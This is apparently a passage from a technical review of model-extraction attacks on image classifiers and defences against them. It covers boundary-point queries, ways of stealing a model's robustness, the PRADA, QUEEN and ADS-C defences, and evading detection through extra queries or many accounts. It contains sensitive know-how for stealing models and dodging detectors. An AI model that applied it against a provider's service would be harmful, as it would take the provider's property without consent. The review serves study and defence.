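Here η controls the step size, and the steps shrink as the two scores converge. The small constant c moves the point across the boundary, where the search stops. The method discards points that land in a third class or need more than ten steps. The student is then trained on the teacher's soft labels for the original images and the boundary points.

The table shows the accuracy of three students on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The teacher's accuracy was 92.55%.

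| Student | True labels only | With the teacher's soft labels | With boundary points as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 8 | 86.02% | 86.66% | 87.32% |
| ResNet 14 | 89.11% | 89.75% | 90.34% |
| ResNet 20 | 90.16% | 90.77% | 91.23% |

Boundary points improved on ordinary distillation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. For the smallest student, DeepFool examples added 0.3 percentage points, FGSM examples 0.4 and random noise less than 0.1. Heo and colleagues favoured target classes that the teacher distinguished poorly from the original class, and choosing target classes at random instead removed about a third of the gain.

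These gains are small, even with direct access to the teacher's boundary. But the students already had 50,000 labelled images, which left little to improve, and the gain was larger when Heo and colleagues cut the training set to as little as a fifth of its size. An attacker with few images might therefore benefit more, although they would have to estimate the boundary from the substitute. Heo and colleagues also had to phase out the boundary points over the first three-quarters of training, because students that used them to the end became less accurate.

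Heo and colleagues compared the boundaries directly by finding, for each test image, a change that took it across the teacher's boundary and a change that took it across the student's. One measure divides the length of the shorter change by the length of the longer one. The other is the cosine of the angle between the changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a refused applicant needs 0.10 more income to cross the bank's boundary but 0.08 less debt to cross the substitute's, the first measure is 0.8 and the second is 0.

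Ordinary distillation mainly made the distances more alike, while training on boundary points made both the distances and the directions more alike. This is evidence that training on boundary points changes where the student's boundary lies. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the measures use the same kind of point that the student trained on. The measures also require the victim's gradients, so researchers can use them to evaluate a copy but an attacker can't.

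### Copying a victim's robustness

Some providers use adversarial training to make their models resist adversarial examples. This method adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A copy with the same boundary as the victim would have the same robust accuracy.

A large gap in robust accuracy between the victim and the copy implies that their boundaries differ close to real images. If the victim answers correctly for every permitted change to a picture, but an attack finds a change that makes the copy answer wrongly, the two models disagree on that altered picture. Similar robust accuracy doesn't imply similar boundaries, since the attacker could make a model robust by adversarial training without matching the victim's boundary.

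*Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced BEST, an attack that aims to copy both the victim's accuracy and its robustness. Its queries are "uncertain examples", to which the substitute gives nearly the same probability for every class. The attacker makes them with PGD, but each step moves the substitute's prediction closer to 1/K for each of K classes instead of pushing the picture into a wrong class. The victim returns a hard label, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the process repeats with new examples made using the updated substitute.

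The victim in the main test was a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a pretrained substitute of the same architecture. The results below are for hard labels and the final version of each copy. Robust accuracy is accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Queries | Fidelity | Task accuracy | Robust accuracy |
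|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 81.58% | 74.12% | 1.92% |
| Adversarial examples (Papernot's method) | 71.36% | 63.96% | 12.08% |
| Uncertain examples (BEST) | 82.34% | 71.50% | 29.12% |

The copy trained on natural queries almost equalled BEST's on fidelity and beat it on task accuracy, but it gained almost none of the victim's robustness. Training on adversarial queries gave the copy some of that robustness but lowered its fidelity by ten points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which they say happens because models classify adversarial examples with high confidence. They also tested *CloudLeak*, whose adversarial queries produced a copy about as accurate and as fragile as the one trained on natural queries. They think this is because *CloudLeak* makes its examples in advance, and these transfer less well than examples made as the substitute improves.

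BEST's success depends partly on random augmentation, not just on the type of query. When Li and colleagues stopped augmenting the images before altering them, fidelity fell to 77.90% and robust accuracy to 18.46%. BEST also sends new queries each time it passes through the images, so 5,000 images can produce more than 5,000 queries, and one detection test ran past 6,000. This makes its advantage per query hard to calculate.

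### Uncertain or adversarial queries?

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) later gave a different ranking. Yuan, Chen and colleagues also copied a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, but their attacker started from 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. They tested PGD adversarial queries, uncertain examples and their own "high-entropy examples". The results below are for a ResNet-18 copy, with robust accuracy measured against PGD.

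| Queries | Task accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 34.76% | 20.32% |
| Uncertain examples | 43.98% | 15.78% |
| High-entropy examples | 49.38% | 19.60% |

Here adversarial queries produced a more robust but less accurate copy than uncertain examples did. Results with a MobileNet copy were similar. The different image source and the stronger adversarial attack could both explain why the ranking changed.

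Yuan and colleagues argue that aiming for equal probabilities pushes queries towards the point where all the classes meet, leaving most of the boundary unexplored. They generate their own examples by maximising the entropy of the substitute's prediction, with no limit on how far a picture may change. But both papers define BEST's objective as the divergence of the prediction from equal probabilities, which for K classes is ln K minus the entropy. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising entropy, so the difference between the methods must come from the limit or from implementation details.

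The tests with MobileNet support the first explanation. Restoring the limit reduced robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while switching to BEST's objective reduced it only to 18.26%. Larger changes therefore seem to have helped more than the new definition of uncertainty.

Yuan and colleagues then replaced the real images with generated ones. The copy's task accuracy was 77.86% and its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 39.51%, which were 4.71 and 8.40 points below the victim's. A copy can evidently acquire much of a victim's robustness from hard labels. But both figures measure correctness, not how often the two models give the same answer to the same altered image.

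### Are robust victims easier to copy?

Adversarial training might affect how easily an attacker can copy a model. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared one ordinary classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with eight adversarially trained ones. The attacker queried them with ImageNet photographs and received soft labels.

| Queries | Fidelity, ordinary victim | Fidelity, adversarially trained victims |
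|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.50% | 59.73–65.83% |
| 25,000 | 72.01% | 72.62–78.74% |
| 50,000 | 84.84% | 84.62–87.37% |

The adversarially trained victims were easier to copy in every case at the two smaller query budgets, and in seven of eight cases at the largest. The biggest gain fell from 8.3 points at 15,000 queries to 2.5 at 50,000. At least one figure may be wrong, because two different victims have identical results at both smaller budgets, but that wouldn't change the overall pattern.

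Khaled and colleagues also say that copies of robust victims were as robust as the victims. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' result for natural queries, probably because the tests differed. Khaled and colleagues' discussion indicates that they made the adversarial examples against the victim. That is an easier test for the copy than a direct attack, because many of the examples may have failed to transfer to it.

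The attacker in that study used only natural queries. *RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker that made adversarial queries using FGSM with random targets, and found that adversarial training slightly protected the victim. Across four image datasets, each with hard and soft labels, this training lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.8 to 4.1 points in seven of eight cases and raised it by 1.1 points in the other.

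This may be because a robust victim's boundary lies further from real images, so small alterations are less likely to cross it and the victim's answers reveal less. But the falls are small, and Chakraborty and colleagues report accuracy, so a slightly less accurate victim could also produce them. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the type of query reverses the effect.

### How close can ordinary training get?

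Better queries can't remove all the differences, because training involves chance. It starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. If two substitutes trained on the same answers disagree on an input, at most one can match the victim there. So if they disagree on a share d of inputs, their average fidelity is at most 1 − d/2, or 95% when they disagree on 10% of inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much chance matters in their Fashion-MNIST experiment by giving some substitutes the same starting weights and order of training data as the victim. The only randomness left came from small irregularities in the graphics card's calculations, but fidelity was still just 93.7% on the test set, 73.6% on adversarial examples and 65.7% on random inputs. With different random choices, test-set fidelity was almost the same at 93.4%, but fidelity on adversarial examples and random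 inputs was five to seven points lower.

They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set couldn't exceed about 93.4% on the test set. This limit applies only to that victim and training method. With 4,000 queries, the same researchers reached 93.99% on CIFAR-10 and 97.61% on house numbers using MixMatch, a training method that also learns from images the attacker hasn't sent to the victim. With only 250 queries, MixMatch reached 88.79% on CIFAR-10, more than ordinary training reached with 4,000.

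The Fashion-MNIST experiment also kept the queries fixed. It shows that many decision boundaries fit the same set of answers, but not how far additional adversarial queries would narrow down those boundaries.

Two theoretical results limit extraction more broadly. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that behave unusually on only a tiny part of the input space, like the bank's hidden pocket of refusals. If each input feature can take p values, the attacker may need about p^k queries to find a pocket that depends on k features. With 256 shades per pixel and k = 3, that is about 17 million queries. Missing a pocket this small would barely affect fidelity, but the copy would not be exact. They also cite a proof that the number of examples standard training methods need to learn a random network grows exponentially with its depth. Trained networks have more structure than random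 ones, so the proof doesn't directly limit attacks on real services.

Checking whether the copy matches the victim exactly is hard too. The problem is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both networks, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Recovering the weights exactly avoids the randomness of training, but requires the special conditions of the cryptanalytic attacks.

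### Copies with the same fidelity

If many substitute models can fit the same set of answers, an attacker may get one that treats individuals quite differently from another. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines this for models that use US census data to predict income, employment and whether people have moved house. The researchers copied each victim once with each of two attacks. They then made 5,000 variants of each copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its neurons. With the Knockoff Nets attack, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three tasks.

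Ambiguity and discrepancy both measure disagreement with the original copy. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one variant gives a different answer. Discrepancy is the share for whom the variant that disagrees most gives a different answer. The results below apply when at most 3% of neurons were off.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
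| Moving house | 40–100% | close to 0% |

Discrepancy is a better guide than ambiguity to what an attacker should expect. With 5,000 variants, ambiguity can approach 100% even if each variant differs on only a few people, as long as those people differ from variant to variant. The results for moving house look like an extreme case of this. The variants come from altering one finished copy, so repeating the whole attack could produce more or less variation. Neither attack used adversarial queries, so the experiment doesn't test whether querying boundary points would make the copies more alike.

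A copy can also disagree with the victim more often on some groups than on others. Suppose a copy of the bank's model has 95% fidelity on 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a minority. If all 50 disagreements involve minority applicants whom the bank's model would approve and the copy refuses, the copy's approval rate for that group is 25 percentage points lower than the bank's. In the census experiments, differences in outcomes between Black and white people varied among copies with similar fidelity.

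## Can a provider detect or blunt adversarial queries?

Providers can often spot adversarial queries early, because queries made from a few seed images have unnaturally regular distances between them. Most attackers would have to send more extra queries to avoid the best-known detector than they save by using adversarial examples. Providers can also alter the model's answers, but this does little against an attacker who uses only the top predicted class.

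### How PRADA watches a customer's queries

Juuti and colleagues proposed a detector, PRADA, alongside their attacks. It doesn't try to recognise individual adversarial examples. It looks at how far apart one customer's queries are. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of ordinary queries. The detector works as follows:

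1. The victim classifies the new query.
2. The detector compares the query with stored queries from the same customer that the victim put in the same class, and records the distance to the nearest one. For images, this is the straight-line distance between their pixel values.
3. The detector stores the new query only if that distance is large enough, which saves memory. The cut-off is the mean distance for the stored queries minus one standard deviation.
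4. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that are over three standard deviations from the mean. It then applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a score W of at most 1. Lower scores mean a worse fit to a bell curve.
5. If W is below a threshold δ, the detector raises an alarm.

Papernot's method stands out because it changes pixels by a fixed amount. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 picture changes by 0.1, the altered picture is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, regardless of the image. Clipping at black or white shortens some of these distances, but they still cluster instead of forming a bell curve.

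The detector compares only queries that the victim gives the same label, so it measures the distance between a seed and its altered copy only if their labels match. Every adversarial query that fails to transfer meets this condition, so the queries that correct the substitute are also likely to be the easiest to detect.

### How soon the alarm sounds

The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it. The last column is the share of blocks of 50 ordinary queries that set off at least one false alarm.

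| Victim and threshold δ | Papernot's method | Iterative FGSM, random targets | Random colour shifts | Tramèr's line search | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 120 | 140 | not tested | 5,560 | 0.0% |
| Digits, 0.96 | 120 | 130 | not tested | 5,560 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 | 0.6% |
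| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 | 0.1%, without image sequences |

Every attack except the line search began with unaltered seeds, 100 for digits and 430 for traffic signs. When PRADA detected these attacks, it usually did so within 50 synthetic queries. If the provider blocked the attacker then, the substitute would be little better than one trained on the seeds alone. The attacker would lose most of the roughly 15 percentage points of agreement that the full attack with random targets gained on each victim.

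On traffic signs, PRADA missed the random-target attack at the two looser thresholds because the attack's queries were about as far apart as natural photographs. Raising δ to 0.94 caught the attack but also set off many false alarms on repeated photographs of the same sign. A car approaching a sign may photograph it 30 times, and these pictures are close to each other but far from pictures of other signs. The 0.1% in the table excludes such sequences. Carmakers are obvious customers for a traffic-sign classifier, and Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be usable everywhere.

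Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many customers. Each simulated customer sent about 6,000 images, or 120 blocks, so a rate of 0.6% means an average of about 0.7 flagged blocks per customer. The alarms may be concentrated among a few customers, but a provider that automatically blocked flagged customers would still lose some legitimate business.

Yu and colleagues tested PRADA on their own attacks and also found that detection depended on the threshold, δ. For the traffic-sign victim, a threshold of 0.92 missed PGD, Carlini-Wagner, FeatureAdversary and one of three versions of FeatureFool, while 0.97 caught all of them after 110 queries. For the flower victim, a threshold of 0.90 caught every attack within 350 queries. The best flower substitute was only 32% accurate with 510 queries, so an alarm by query 350 would have stopped the attack before it produced a useful copy. The 0.97 threshold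 is less practical, since Juuti and colleagues already had too many false alarms on traffic-sign sequences at 0.94.

### Does avoiding detection cancel the saving?

An attacker can avoid detection by PRADA, but Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 3 to 10 extra queries for each one in the original attack.

The measured savings are mostly much smaller. On flowers, about 2,040 Carlini-Wagner queries gave the same accuracy as 2,550 random photographs. Adding three times as many queries to avoid detection would bring the total to 8,160, more than three times the number of photographs. FeatureFool's best result was on NSFW images, where just under 500 queries matched 1,500 photographs, but avoiding detection would raise the total to nearly 2,000.

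This comparison is rough because the overhead and the savings come from different attacks. It also assumes that natural photographs wouldn't raise an alarm. Juuti and colleagues' tests with simulated customers support this assumption for digits and traffic signs, including pictures from datasets that the victim models hadn't trained on. The tests didn't include the unrelated ImageNet photographs that Knockoff Nets uses.

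Attackers with only a few seeds can't switch to natural photographs. For them, even an elevenfold increase in queries wouldn't cancel the saving over colour shifts, which was at least 128-fold in the 2026 rerun on MNIST, although colour shifts were a weak baseline. Price may not deter attackers either, since 8,160 queries would cost about $24 at Microsoft's rate for the flower classifier. The extra queries are a more serious obstacle if the provider also limits how many each customer can send.

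### Judging one input at a time

Yu and colleagues also proposed a detector that evaluates each input separately, regardless of which account sent it. This detector can block the first adversarial query, whereas PRADA needs over 100 distances before it can evaluate a customer.

A single-input detector needs a baseline for ordinary inputs. Juuti and colleagues point out that methods for detecting adversarial examples often assume that customers' inputs resemble the victim's training data. A customer with an unusual camera could therefore trigger false alarms. These methods may also miss attacks that don't use adversarial examples, such as Tramèr's line search, and there is no perturbation to detect when the attacker sends unaltered photographs.

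A provider could get stronger evidence by combining its judgements about single inputs. Suppose a detector flags 90% of adversarial queries and 5% of ordinary ones. If the provider refuses every flagged input, a customer who sends 2,000 ordinary pictures loses 100 answers, and an attacker who sends 2,000 adversarial queries still gets 200. But if the provider counts flags per account, it sees 1,800 for the attacker and 100 for the customer, and can easily tell them apart.

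### Answers that mislead the substitute

Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the victim model's second- or third-ranked class to a suspected attacker instead of blocking them. If the attacker has altered a picture of a shirt and the provider returns "coat", the attacker will think the picture has crossed the model's decision boundary when it hasn't. Any customer whom the detector flagged by mistake would also get wrong answers.

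*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) alters the returned probabilities according to how much a customer has already learned about each class. It uses the victim model's internal features to place each query on a plane, and finds the centre of each class's training images. It treats queries near a centre as the most revealing, because classifiers in a preliminary experiment learned more from central images than from peripheral ones. Typical examples may help a substitute learn the classes before boundary points help it refine them, which would reconcile this result with the seemingly contradictory case for boundary queries.

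Each new query near a centre covers a small part of the region around it. Once a customer's queries have covered a set share of the region (20% in the main test), QUEEN starts falsifying its answers to further queries there. QUEEN alters the probabilities from the start for queries outside these regions, where many boundary queries probably fall.

The falsified answers are meant to push the substitute the wrong way during training. If the victim gives a class probability p and the substitute gives it q, QUEEN is designed to return 2q − p. Suppose the victim gives "shirt" 90% and the substitute gives it 60%. The provider returns 30%, so training lowers the substitute's probability instead of raising it. With the usual loss, the push on the substitute's scores is proportional to the returned probability minus q. Returning 2q − p instead of p changes that difference from p − q to q − p, so the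 push is equally strong but in the opposite direction. The provider can't see the attacker's substitute, so it estimates q with models trained on parts of its own data. It also has to adjust any result that isn't a valid set of probabilities.

The table shows the accuracy of substitutes for a CIFAR-10 victim. The attacker sent either 50,000 natural images or adversarial queries made from 1,000 seeds with a version of Papernot's method.

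| How the attacker uses the answers | Natural, no defence | Natural, QUEEN | Adversarial, no defence | Adversarial, QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the probabilities | 87.42% | 10.00% | 63.51% | 10.00% |
| Uses only the top class | 83.78% | 81.17% | 63.51% | 61.45% |
| Tries to undo the alteration (D-DAE+) | 87.42% | 50.24% | 74.41% | 40.88% |
| Tries to undo the alteration (pBayes) | 87.42% | 84.24% | 74.41% | 65.33% |

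The 63.51% for training on the probabilities is probably a misprint for 74.41%, since without a defence there is no alteration to undo.

QUEEN reduced substitutes trained directly on its probabilities to the accuracy of random guessing. When attackers used only the top class, their substitutes lost 2 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, about as much as the victim itself, which fell from 92.74% to 90.01%. Against the most effective attack, QUEEN lowered the substitute's accuracy by 3 points with natural queries and by 9 with adversarial ones, making adversarial queries even less competitive.

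Returning only hard labels is a simpler defence than QUEEN. It limited the best substitute made with adversarial queries to 65.42%, almost the same as with QUEEN, and the victim lost no accuracy. But customers would lose the probabilities, which some of them need.

### Keeping the top class honest

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) also alters probabilities but never changes the top class. The provider uses its own small model to estimate which changes would harm a substitute most. These changes mainly raise probabilities that were low in the victim's original output.

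The provider limits the strength of the alteration for each input so that the top class stays ahead. Let gⱼ be the top class's lead over class j in logits, and let cⱼ be how quickly the alteration closes that lead as its strength increases. For every class with a positive cⱼ, the strength can be at most (gⱼ − 0.05)/cⱼ. If "shirt" leads "coat" by 2 and cⱼ is 10, the maximum strength is 0.195. If the lead is 0.05 or less, the provider leaves the answer unaltered.

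In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker sent 50,000 natural images. The defence lowered the accuracy of a substitute trained on the probabilities from 81.44% to 51.80%, and its fidelity from 83% to 52%. But a substitute trained on hard labels still reached 81.55% accuracy, so the attacker could ignore the probabilities. Hard labels were enough because the victim was so confident, with a median top probability above 99.999%, that its soft labels revealed little more. Soft labels helped the attacker much more in ActiveThief.

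The limit leaves the probabilities most accurate near the victim's boundary. With two classes, a lead of 0.05 means about 51.2% against 48.8%. Only about 0.4% of ordinary images were close enough to a tie to get unaltered answers, but an attacker who could reach the victim's boundary would get them much more often. Just above the cut-off, the permitted alteration is still small. However, adversarial queries don't reliably land near the victim's boundary. Ullah and Khojasteh tested only natural queries, so their results don't show how much an attacker would gain.

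They also describe near-ties as the richest source of information about how classes relate, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. On CIFAR-100, altering the answers to near-ties heavily enough to reduce the victim's accuracy by 6 points lowered the substitute's accuracy only from 29.95% to 29.15%. Altering the answers to randomly chosen inputs, with about the same loss of accuracy for the victim, lowered it to 25.9%. The substitute evidently learned little from near-ties among natural images, although adversarial queries could differ. A provider that wants to alter every answer can set a minimum strength for the alterations, which reduced the victim's accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

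### Random answers

The spiking networks that Moshruba and Parsa studied can label the same image differently each time, because each pixel sends pulses at random, with brighter pixels sending them more often. Over 25 repeats, the network gave its most common label 99.7% of the time for ordinary digits but only 63.6% of the time for uniform random images. Labels should vary most where two classes nearly tie, so this randomness could affect boundary queries more than ordinary customers' queries.

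Moshruba and Parsa used the same four attacks on spiking and conventional victims. On average, copies of spiking victims had 38% lower fidelity on random images, and their targeted adversarial examples transferred 54% less often. Fidelity on test images was usually similar or higher for spiking victims. The clearest exception was MNIST with random targets, where it was 91.3% for the spiking victim, compared with 98.4% for the conventional one.

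Most of this protection came from the random answers. If a victim gives its most common label only 63.6% of the time, even a perfect substitute can't match its answers more often than that. After adjusting for this limit, the average gap in fidelity on random images shrank from 38% to 8%.

An attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries. On MNIST, querying each input five times raised the targeted transferability of Papernot's method from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the conventional victim (11.4%). The total query budget didn't change, so the attacker labelled only a fifth as many different inputs, yet test-set fidelity stayed at about 90%. Moshruba and Parsa tested this attacker only on MNIST.

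The remaining six-point gap in test-set fidelity is harder to explain, since ordinary digits nearly always got the same label. The substitute's architecture, which matched only the conventional victim's, may have contributed. Random answers can also make the service worse for ordinary customers. On CIFAR-10, the spiking victim was 72.56% accurate and the conventional one was 80.21% accurate.

### Queries from many accounts

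PRADA examines each customer's queries separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid it. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers could counter this by checking IP addresses, but they don't test the idea.

Attackers do use many accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a February 2026 report by Anthropic, which said that a campaign to copy its language model Claude had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. PRADA was tested on image classifiers, so those tests can't show whether a similar detector would have detected this campaign. A provider could pool queries from different accounts, but this would mix the attacker's queries with those of ordinary customers, which could hide the unusual distances.

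ADS-C avoids this problem because it alters answers in the same way for everyone. But it leaves hard labels unchanged, and Papernot's method needs only those labels.
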